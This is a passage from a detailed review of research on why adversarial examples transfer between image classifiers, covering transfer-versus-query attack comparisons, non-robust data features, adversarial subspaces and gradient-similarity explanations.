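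Taking the best of three attacks also makes the baseline stronger than any one of them. If a single black-box attack on the hypothetical target above had a mean distortion of 11.6 instead of 10, the average score of DI with a random source would be 0. So a baseline only 16% weaker would remove the negative result for DI, and one 12% weaker would remove it for TAIG, but the baseline would have to be about 70% weaker to remove it for DWP. Only the DWP result strongly supports the claim that a random source does clearly worse than a black-box attack. For DI and TAIG, a more cautious reading is that a random source does about as well as a black-box attack with thousands of queries, and slightly worse than the best of three.

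An attacker who can make even a modest number of queries also has no reason to choose a source at random. They can craft a perturbation on each of the 45 candidates without contacting the target, and then try them all. A full line search for each takes 360 queries per image, but the attacker can use fewer. They find the smallest distortion for the first source, then submit every other perturbation once at the shortest length found so far, continuing the search only when the target mislabels the image. If the candidates come in random order, a new best one turns up about 4.4 times in 45 on average, so the total is around 80 queries. Maho and colleagues did not run this attack, but their best-source scores show roughly what it would achieve, provided that the label changes only once along each line. With DI, it would score roughly 0.52 with a small fraction of the baseline's queries. The attacker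 would need 45 times as much computation as with a single source.

The ideal line search favours transfer, so it strengthens the negative result for random sources but makes the best-source scores slightly too high.

Removing the target's family from the candidates lowers the scores, since relatives are often good sources. Some pairs of similar networks score close to 0.7. But most targets have only two or three relatives among the 48 networks, so even if they all scored 0.7, putting them back would raise DI's average for a random source only from −0.16 to about −0.12. The best-source scores could rise much more, because one good relative is enough to raise them. An attacker who has reason to believe that the target is, say, a modified ResNet is therefore better placed than these scores suggest.

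The average for a random choice also depends on which networks are in the collection, and it would be higher without DPN68b and other poor sources. It describes an attacker with no knowledge, which is a useful reference point. But few attackers would be as likely to choose an obscure network as a popular one, so the average is not an estimate of what attackers do in practice.

### The mean and the number of images

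A few very bad images can make the score negative. For a source–target pair with the same reference means as before, 0.2 and 10, the score drops by 0.12 if one of the 100 images needs a distortion of 129 instead of 10, as the tram photograph did with its worst source. That drop is as large as the negative average for TAIG. So a negative average does not mean that a random source does worse than the black-box attack on most images.

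With only 100 images, chance also affects the measured success rate. If the true rate is near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with anything from about 40% to 60%. Results vary even with 1,000 images. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size from their collection and found that the transfer success between two networks could differ by up to 12.5 points from one sample to another. Chance alone would put the two most extreme of these samples about 12 points apart if the true rate is near 50%, because the standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.6 points.

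Maho and colleagues average over thousands of pairs of networks, but they use the same 100 photographs for every pair. Averaging over the pairs reduces the effect of peculiarities in single networks, but not in the images. The table also gives no margins of error, so I can't conclude much from the difference between −0.16 and −0.12, or between either score and 0.

 The gap of 0.68 between the best and a random source for DI is far too large to come from the choice of photographs.

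The 100 photographs are probably also easier to classify than average, because every network classifies them correctly. Ozbulak and colleagues found that adversarial examples made from an image transfer less often, and need larger perturbations, when the network gives the correct label a much higher probability than the runner-up. The 100 photographs probably include many such images. This should increase the distortions of both transfer and black-box attacks, so it could raise or lower the score.

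### Predicting a single transfer

Average success rates across images and source models matter less to an attacker who has one attempt and must succeed, such as someone trying to get past a face-recognition system at an airport. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that such an attacker cannot rely on transfer, because it is practically impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example will fool a particular target.

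In their first experiment, the attacker had nearly everything except the target's parameters. They trained one source and 100 targets on the same handwritten digits, with the same design and training procedure, so the networks differed only in their random initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the targets. With a larger network and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels, the average was 36%. Examples that fooled all the targets were extremely rare in both cases.

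In another experiment, Katzir and Elovici crafted matching examples on two sources that again differed only in their initial weights. In 80% of cases, the two sources led to the same outcome, success or failure, on a given target. Most of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target. When they excluded those examples, the agreement fell to 27%. Some drop was inevitable because every excluded case counted as an agreement, but 27% is still low for two networks with the same design and training data. If random initial weights alone can change the outcome this much, the best source for a single image may be the best partly by chance.

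The low success rates also have a simpler explanation, which is that the perturbations were short. The attack moves each example only just across the source's decision boundary, so the perturbation is about as short as possible. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that such perturbations transfer badly and that lengthening them helps a great deal. Katzir and Elovici did not lengthen theirs, so their results show that short perturbations transfer unreliably, but are weaker evidence about whether the directions of those perturbations transfer.

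The data also show that transfer is partly predictable. For the handwritten digits, the share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among the 100 examples made from one image, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. Knowing the image therefore helps to predict how many networks an example will fool, although not which ones. The same examples fooled an average of 74% of random forests, which combine many decision trees, but an example's success against the neural networks only weakly predicted its success against the forests (a correlation of 0.24).

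The warning still applies to an attacker who has one attempt and cannot query the target. An attacker who can run a line search does not need to predict whether a direction will work, because they can find out from the target's answers.

### Attackers without the target's training data

All 48 networks in the main experiment were trained on the same data with the same set of labels. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) object that most research on transfer gives the attacker this advantage, which a real attacker may not have. To measure its effect, they downloaded about two million images from Flickr and Google and trained their own source models on some of them, using at most 25 labels instead of ImageNet's 1,000. They then trained a separate network to generate perturbations that fool several source models at once, and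 tested the perturbations on standard ImageNet classifiers.

The table shows the drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. In the last column, the sources had the same training data and the same 1,000 labels as the targets.

| Source models | Own data, 14 labels | Own data, about 25 labels | Target's data and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
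| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

With about 25 labels, an attacker without the target's data and labels did 4 to 14 points worse than one who had them. Transfer therefore benefits from a shared training set but does not require one. Both the data and the number of labels changed between the last two columns, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The experiment also covered images from only six classes. Jalwana and colleagues report accuracy rather than distortion, so we cannot convert the difference into a transferability score.

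A black-box attack needs neither the target's training data nor its full list of labels, so lacking them does not weaken it. But randomly chosen source models would probably score lower on average against a target with private training data than they did in Maho and colleagues' experiment.

### Tests with more models

All 48 networks predate 2023, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) is the closest recent study in scale, with nine attacks run on 181 models. It used a fixed budget and had no black-box baseline, so it cannot test the claim about random sources. Its results do confirm that the right source depends on the target. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4, attacks from ordinary sources raised the average error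 rate of ordinary targets from 24% to 57%, while attacks from defended sources (models trained to resist adversarial examples) raised it to 32% at most. Against defended targets the order was reversed, but the differences were small. Ordinary sources raised the error rate from 28% to 30%, and the best defended source raised it to about 33%.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a different ranking. With 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a distortion budget of 16, attacks made on adversarially trained sources transferred better to both kinds of target than attacks made on ordinary sources. The larger budget is a plausible reason for the disagreement, but the two studies also used different attacks and models. Plotting each source's success rate against distortion would show whether the ranking changes between 4 and 16.

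## Shared features of the data as a cause of transfer

The 48 networks that Maho and colleagues compared all learned from the same photographs, and transfer weakened only somewhat when Jalwana and colleagues trained source models on different photographs of similar things. The data may therefore explain transfer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. If different models learn to rely on the same patterns, an adversarial example that changes those patterns fools many of them.

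### Predictive but fragile patterns

The argument has three premises:

- Ordinary data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
- Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses these patterns alongside the ones that people notice, such as ears and tails.
- The patterns belong to the data, so different models that learn from similar data pick up similar patterns.

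It follows that a perturbation that reverses such a pattern for the source model will often reverse it for the target model too.

Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns for a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for every image:

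$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \ \text{ (useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0 \ \text{ (robust)}.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The values average $+0.02$ in one class and $-0.02$ in the other. A single pixel is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all the values has a mean of $+200$ or $-200$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. If an attacker lowers every value by 0.04, one twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the mean of the sum moves from $+200$ to $-200$, and the sign is then wrong 97.7% of the time. Any model that does well on these data has to use the sum, because nothing else predicts the class well. The same perturbation therefore fools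 every accurate model.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks being nearly linear and having similar weights. The newer argument gives a reason the weights would be similar and does not require the models to be linear.

### Learning from images with wrong labels

To test whether fragile patterns predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost only those patterns did. For each photograph in an ordinary training set, say of a dog, they chose another label, say "cat". They used a targeted attack to change the picture slightly until an ordinary network labelled it a cat, then stored the altered picture with the label "cat". A person would still see a dog. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the attacked network,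 the new network should have learned nothing about real cats.

They chose the new labels either at random, so that a picture's visible content was unrelated to its label, or by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. The fixed rule makes the test harder, because a network that learns to call dog-shaped things cats will misclassify real dogs.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon repeated both versions in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The second data set in each study is a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. Springer and colleagues shrank these photographs to 64 by 64 pixels.

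| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas | CIFAR-10, Springer | ImageNet classes, Ilyas | ImageNet classes, Springer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 46.8% | 87.9% | 49.2% |
| Perturbed, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 21.9% | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Every network trained on wrong labels did better than guessing. The results for the fixed rule are stronger evidence than those for random labels. With random labels, the perturbations might carry a little of the new class's visible appearance, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy this way. With the fixed rule, the visible features of the original class point to the wrong answer, so they should lower accuracy.

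The size of the effect is much less certain. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the fixed rule was about four times chance in the original study but only about twice chance in the repeat. The evidence therefore supports the existence of predictive, fragile patterns, but it doesn't establish how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on them.

Springer and colleagues also tested whether the patterns are artefacts of a data set, unrelated to the object in the picture, or small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They made test images in which only robust features should be useful. For each one, they changed a randomly chosen picture until it produced the same response in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network as the intended test photograph. A classifier that had learned only artefacts should fail on such images. The classifiers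 trained with the fixed rule scored 11% to 14% on the CIFAR-10 version, barely above guessing, and 22% to 24% on the ImageNet version, about twice the guessing rate. At least some of the fragile patterns therefore seem to accompany visible ones, which would make it less surprising that different models learn them. This link is also why Springer and colleagues expected robust source models to transfer well.

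### Patterns that suit one way of training

The networks in these experiments all used supervised learning, which trains a network to predict labels directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern may be useful for this one task without being a real property of the images. They compared supervised learning with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to two altered versions of one photograph, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After training without labels, a simple linear classifier learns the labels from the network's internal responses.

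Li and colleagues made one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. They used the matching procedure just described, with an adversarially trained network for the robust set and an ordinary network for the non-robust set. They then divided each learning method's accuracy with these images by its accuracy with ordinary photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 labels, supervised learning kept 88% of its accuracy with the robust images and 65% with the non-robust ones. The diffusion model kept 86% with the robust images but only 14% with the non-robust ones. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 79% with the robust images and 43% with the non-robust ones.

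This weakens the premise that the patterns belong to the data, because how a model learns from the data evidently matters too. Li and colleagues took the non-robust images from a supervised network, which may have favored supervised learning, but they report that patterns taken from networks trained by the other three methods did not carry over well either.

They also tested transfer directly and found that adversarial examples from a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to two supervised networks with other architectures, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3. The examples transferred poorly to a ResNet-50 trained with the contrastive method. The training method therefore mattered more than the architecture. But the success rates were measured at only one perturbation budget, so the perturbations may just have been too small to fool the contrastive network.

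Transfer requires only that the source and target use the same patterns, even if those patterns aren't useful for every kind of learning. Li and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the argument as an explanation of transfer between supervised classifiers, but they are evidence against the broader claim that any accurate model has to learn the same fragile patterns.

### Learnability and transfer

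If shared patterns cause transfer, an architecture that learns well from one network's perturbations should also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images perturbed with a ResNet-50 and labelled by the fixed rule. They measured each one's accuracy on ordinary photographs, and how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. The architectures with higher accuracy were also easier to fool.

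With only five architectures, some other resemblance to ResNet-50 could explain both results. The two measurements are also related by construction, because an architecture that does not respond to the ResNet-50's perturbations can neither learn from them nor be fooled by them. The accuracy on ordinary photographs is still evidence of shared features, because a network that classifies real cats must have learned from the perturbations some feature that real cats also have.

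Not every adversarial example exploits predictive patterns. In the journal *Distill* in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran described perturbations built not to transfer, and Ilyas and colleagues report that a network trained on them does not become a good classifier. This is consistent with their claim, which was only that predictive patterns are one cause of adversarial examples. It also supports their account of transfer, since the perturbations that were not useful for training also failed to transfer. The small hole that Liu and colleagues found in one network's region for an anemone fish may be a naturally occurring example of this kind.

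### Transfer early in training

Two networks' adversarial directions can align before either network predicts better than chance, which would not be expected if the alignment came from learning the same predictive patterns. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) gave two fully connected networks different random weights and trained them to distinguish cats from dogs on different batches of 128 pictures. After each training step, he measured the angle between the networks' adversarial directions for the same test image, averaged over 100 images. The angle was close to 90° before training, as it would be for two random directions in 3,072 dimensions. After one step it was below 40°, although both networks still had an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Their accuracy began to improve only at steps 3 and 10. Convolutional networks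 showed the same effect.

BenShmuel traces this to the first layer. Each unit there has one weight for every pixel value, and the first training step changes these weights in similar directions in both networks. The average angle between the changes was about 74° to 76°, compared with about 89° for random directions. If the step is large, the changes can outweigh the random starting weights, and the adversarial directions of both networks then follow the changes.

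Different batches probably lead to similar changes because photographs resemble one another in broad ways, such as having large smooth areas, and the change to a unit's weights in a fully connected first layer is a weighted sum of the pictures in the batch. If so, the agreement still comes from the data, but it requires only what pictures have in common in general, not patterns that distinguish cats from dogs. BenShmuel suggests that the effect should appear even with data that contain nothing to learn. He did not test this, but training networks on random labels would show how much agreement arises without predictive patterns.

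The experiment also does not quite show transfer. BenShmuel replaced every angle above 90° with 180° minus that angle, so exactly opposite directions count as perfectly aligned. But a perturbation opposite to the target's adversarial direction would make the target more confident in the correct label. Also, a network with 50% accuracy on two classes makes few correct decisions that depend on the picture, so an attacker has few to reverse.

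In a longer experiment, BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks to distinguish airplanes from cars, with a learning rate of either 0.01 or 0.0001. All reached about the same accuracy, but the angle between the adversarial directions in each pair depended strongly on the learning rate. He suspects that the alignment from the first steps of training persists. The learning rate could also affect which patterns the networks use. In either case, accurate models trained on the same data can share more or less of their adversarial directions depending on how they were trained. The argument from the data alone does not predict this.

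### Adversarial subspaces

Before the work of Ilyas and colleagues, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues studied how many different directions lead from an image to an adversarial example, and how many of these also work on a second model (*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2017). To avoid counting nearly identical directions twice, they looked for directions perpendicular to one another.

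Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the image. A perturbation $r$ raises the loss by roughly $g \cdot r$, so with length $\varepsilon$ it can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$. If an increase of $\gamma$ is enough to change the label, then a direction works when the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert}.$$

The squared cosines between $g$ and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. If each of $k$ directions has a cosine of at least $\alpha$, then $k\alpha^2 \le 1$, so

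$$k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2} = \left(\frac{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

Tramèr and colleagues prove that this number, rounded down, can always be reached unless it exceeds the number of pixel values. If the label changes after one fifth of the largest increase the attacker could achieve, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are 25 such directions.

Since the loss isn't really linear, they built the directions from this formula and then checked each one on the model. With two fully connected networks for handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the source, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. With two convolutional networks, only 15.18 directions fooled the source and 2.24 fooled the target.

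The figure of about 25 dimensions therefore depends on the type of network, and even more on the length of the perturbation. According to the formula, halving the length $\varepsilon$ leaves a quarter of the directions, so 44 would become about 11. Tramèr and colleagues used a length of 5, a distortion of about 0.18 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is nearly twice the distortion Szegedy and colleagues used when they first showed strong transfer with lengthened perturbations.

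Still, the result helps explain how adversarial examples can transfer between networks whose gradients are nearly perpendicular. When the budget is several times larger than the minimum, a direction can work even if it is far from the target's gradient. The overlap also needs an explanation, because two 44-dimensional subspaces placed at random in the 784-dimensional space of digit images would almost surely have no direction in common.

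An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues points to the data as a cause of transfer. They took images of 3s and 7s, computed the average 3 and the average 7, and moved every image a distance of 4 towards the average of the other class. They used no model to compute this perturbation, yet it lowered the accuracy of all four types of model they tried.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on shifted images |
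|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The convolutional network was the most robust. Some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit, so the perturbation is small but visible, and the pattern it changes makes sense to people.

### The distance between decision boundaries

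Tramèr and colleagues also measured how close the decision boundaries of two models lie. They moved from an image in a fixed direction until the first model changed its label, did the same with the second model, and took the difference between the two distances. The directions led towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, or a random point with a different label. The distance for the second model is essentially the one that Maho and colleagues later used to measure transfer.

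For most pairs of models and in all three directions, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. In the adversarial direction, the boundary of a neural network for digits was 1.64 from the image on average, and the gap between it and a second network's boundary averaged 0.32. A perturbation of length 1.96, about 20% longer than the minimum, would therefore typically fool both networks, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' results with lengthened perturbations. If the second network had been trained on adversarial examples, the gap rose to 0.63, but the sum of 2.27 was still well below the attack's perturbation length of 5.

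These are averages over small, simple images, and some images will have much larger gaps. The gaps in the adversarial direction were also much larger when the source was a support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples). Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to the way their version handled ten classes.

### Vulnerable models without transfer

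Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case showing that two accurate but vulnerable models do not always share adversarial examples. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Then they added a mark to two pixels at the centre of every image, giving the pixels opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

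Neither pixel alone nor any weighted sum of the two predicts the digit, so the linear model cannot use the mark. But their product is always negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. The quadratic model can multiply pixels and learned to rely on the mark, so an attacker can fool it by changing the sign of one of the two pixels. This change does not affect the linear model, and the ordinary perturbations that fool the linear model leave the product intact. Both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but neither model's perturbations transferred to the other. To fool both, an attacker had to combine the two perturbations.

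The mark is a predictive, fragile pattern in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues' argument requires. But their premise that different models learn the same patterns fails here, because one of the models cannot represent the mark. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural data set behaves this way. Modern image networks can all represent very complicated patterns, so a complete failure of transfer between them seems unlikely, though differences in what they learn most easily could still make transfer worse between some pairs than others.

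### Perturbing the input and perturbing the representation

Two models can respond to the same patterns in an image and still encode them differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that this difference decides which perturbations can transfer. They consider a network that first turns an image into a list of $H$ numbers, its representation $\phi(x)$, and then takes a weighted sum of them:

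$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

A second network has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks return the same output for every input. Any perturbation of the image therefore has the same effect on both.

A perturbation $\delta$ added to the representation can affect the two networks differently. It changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta = w \cdot Q\delta$. For example, the first network might represent an input as two numbers and return the first, while the second network stores the same numbers in reverse order and returns the second. Adding 1 to the first stored number in each network then raises the first network's output by 1 but leaves the second's unchanged.

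To see how much effect carries over in general, let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths. The most effective perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ against the first network points along its weights, $\delta = \varepsilon w / \lVert w \rVert$. It changes the first network's output by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$ and the second network's by $\varepsilon\, w \cdot Qw / \lVert w \rVert$. The ratio of the two is

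$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The last step holds because $Qw$ is as long as $w$.

A random rotation sends $w$ in a random direction, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The ratio has mean 0 and variance $1/H$, and its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 512 dimensions this is about 0.035, so a perturbation of the representation typically keeps about 3.5% of its effect, and half the time that effect has the opposite sign. Gupta and colleagues' bound on large values implies that the ratio's absolute value exceeds 0.2 in fewer than one case in 10,000.

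The proof that input perturbations transfer is trivial because it assumes that the two networks compute the same function, and so make the same mistakes. Real networks compute different functions. They agree on most ordinary photographs but can still disagree on perturbed ones, as the example with the two marked pixels shows. The calculation therefore explains why perturbations of the representation fail to transfer, but the transfer of input perturbations still needs another explanation, such as shared patterns in the data.

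Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds and reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They chose 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another specific class. They crafted the perturbation on one, three, five or seven of the networks, adding it either to the images or to the output of an internal layer.

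Perturbations of the images succeeded on the remaining networks about as often as on the source networks, or slightly less often. Perturbations of an internal layer fooled the source networks just as well but rarely transferred. Those of the first layer sometimes did, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there. Using more source networks or a larger budget made no apparent difference to transfer.

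The contrast is clear, but the image perturbations in Gupta and colleagues' test may have been very large, with budgets from 0.25 to 1.0 in the max norm. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about four times the usual 16/255, enough to draw visible parts of the other class on the image. Katzir and Elovici found much weaker transfer between similarly matched networks when the perturbations were minimal, so the near-perfect transfer in Gupta and colleagues' test may not hold for small perturbations.

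### Classifiers with hand-designed features

If perturbations change patterns in the image itself, they should also affect classifiers that do not learn their features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed method. HOG divides a greyscale image into small cells and records the strength of the edges in each cell at each of a few orientations. A conventional classifier then predicts the label from these numbers. Because HOG discards the exact pixel values, it might filter out small perturbations.

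Hsain and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 4 or 8, and tested them on four types of classifier with eight HOG settings. At a budget of 4, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 17% to 59% of its original value. It lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by 14%.

These drops may be weaker evidence for patterns that all image classifiers share than they look, because Hsain and colleagues perturbed the training set and appear to report accuracies on images the classifiers had been trained on. The table compares these accuracies with those from cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images left out of its training. All the figures are for the basic HOG setting and a budget of 4.

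| Classifier | Cross-validation, unaltered | Reported, unaltered | Reported, one-step attack | Reported, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by the most similar images in its training set, and for a training image these include the image itself. On the attacked training images, it was still more accurate than on new, unaltered images. Most of its drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing this advantage, which any change to the image might cause. The same goes for the decision tree and the kernel support vector machine. The linear support vector machine, which lost about a third of its accuracy under attack,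 gives the most reliable result because it did almost as well on new images as on its training images.

The one-step attack did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to VGG-16. Another possible explanation is that the one-step attack distorts the image more, because it moves nearly every pixel value by the full 4, while PGD leaves many values short of the limit. Hsain and colleagues report no test with random noise. Such noise barely affected the neural networks of Szegedy and colleagues, but it creates false edges in smooth areas, and HOG may be sensitive to these. Testing random noise with the same distortion as the one-step attack would show how much of the linear classifier's loss comes from the adversarial direction.

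## Gradient similarity and loss smoothness as causes of transfer

If two networks rely on the same fragile patterns, the same changes to an image should raise the loss of both. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a simple formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over from the source to the target.

### A small step along the source's gradient

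Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss at the original image. A small perturbation $r$ changes the target's loss by about $r \cdot g_t$. The attacker does not know $g_t$, so they follow $g_s$ instead. A step of Euclidean length $e$ in that direction is $r = e\,g_s / \lVert g_s \rVert$, and it raises the target's loss by about

$$r \cdot g_t = e\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = e\,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta,$$

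where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient similarity of the two models. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and if it is negative the step makes the target's loss fall.

A white-box attack steps along $g_t$ and raises the loss by $e \lVert g_t \rVert$, the largest increase possible for a step of length $e$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of this increase that a transfer attack achieves. If the target's gradient has length 3 and the step has length 0.5, a white-box attack raises the loss by 1.5, and a transfer attack with a cosine of 0.2 raises it by 0.3.

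The length of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is, and it is the same for every source. The source affects the result only through the cosine between its gradient and the target's. The length of the source's gradient cancels out, so being easy to fool does not in itself make a source better.

If the budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, the best small step moves every value by $e$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. The surviving fraction is then

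$$\frac{\sum_i \text{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|}.$$

If the signs of the two gradients agree on pixel values that account for 55% of the target's total absolute gradient, the fraction is $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$.

### From cosine to distortion

Suppose the target makes a mistake once its loss has risen by $\gamma$. A white-box attack needs a step of length $\gamma / \lVert g_t \rVert$ and a transfer attack needs $\gamma / (\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta)$, so

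$$\text{transfer distortion} \approx \frac{\text{white-box distortion}}{\cos\theta}.$$

With a cosine of 0.1, the transfer attack needs ten times the distortion.

A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84°, but it is about 39 times as large as a random direction would typically give. In an image with 150,528 pixel values, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 1/388$, or 0.0026.

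Even a much smaller cosine can be useful to an attacker. Against CoatLite-small, Maho and colleagues' white-box attack needed a distortion of 0.19 and their black-box attack needed 9.7, so a transfer attack matches the black-box attack if its direction has a cosine of only $0.19/9.7 \approx 0.02$. We can convert their average scores for DI in the same way. On the hypothetical target with a white-box mean of 0.2, a random source needed a distortion of 11.6 and the best source 4.9, which correspond to cosines of about 0.017 and 0.041. These equivalents are rough, since DI does not simply follow the gradient and the distortions are averages over images, but they suggest that good and bad sources can both look nearly perpendicular to the target.

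The same arithmetic fits the early ImageNet results. Liu and colleagues raised the distortion to about 23 before their examples transferred well. If their networks had a white-box distortion of about 0.2, a cosine of 0.009 would have been enough for the examples to transfer.

The comparison with random directions exaggerates the significance of a small cosine for a single image. Image gradients may not spread evenly over all 150,528 dimensions. If the gradients of all networks lay in the same 2,500 dimensions, two unrelated gradients would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. But the sign would still be random, so a positive average over many images would be evidence of a shared direction.

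### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula holds for small steps, but a transfer attack needs large ones when the cosine between the source and target gradients is small. At fifty times the white-box distortion, the target's gradient may point in a completely different direction than it did at the original input.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracks the cosine between the source and target models' gradients during a many-step attack, for tens of model pairs. After the first few steps, the gradients tend to become less similar. One proposed reason is that a model's gradient depends on its label probabilities. Each step of the attack changes these probabilities differently in the two models, which makes their next gradients differ more.

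How far the approximation can be trusted depends on the smoothness of the loss. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, call a model $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes its loss gradient by more than $\beta d$. A small $\beta$ means a smooth model, and $\beta = 0$ means that the loss is linear. If the target is $\beta$-smooth, a step of length $e$ along the source's gradient raises its loss by at least

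$$e\,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta e^2.$$

Lengthening the step helps at first, but the second term eventually outweighs the first. The largest guaranteed rise is $\lVert g_t \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta / (2\beta)$, which is proportional to the square of the cosine. With a cosine of 0.1, the guaranteed rise is only 1% of that for a white-box attacker. This is a worst case, because curvature can also help the attacker, but it shows why the formula is least reliable for weakly aligned models.

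In experiments where the attacker altered training data, Demontis and colleagues report cases where a transfer attack beat a white-box attack, which the formula implies is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1. They explain that the white-box attack can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the target's loss, whereas an attack on a smoother source gets past it.

### Sources with irregular or unstable losses

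Local peaks can also make an attack overfit to the source. If the source's loss has many small peaks, the attack may stop at one that exists only because of the particular images the source was trained on. If the loss is smoother, the attack is more likely to reach a broad region where other models' losses are high too.

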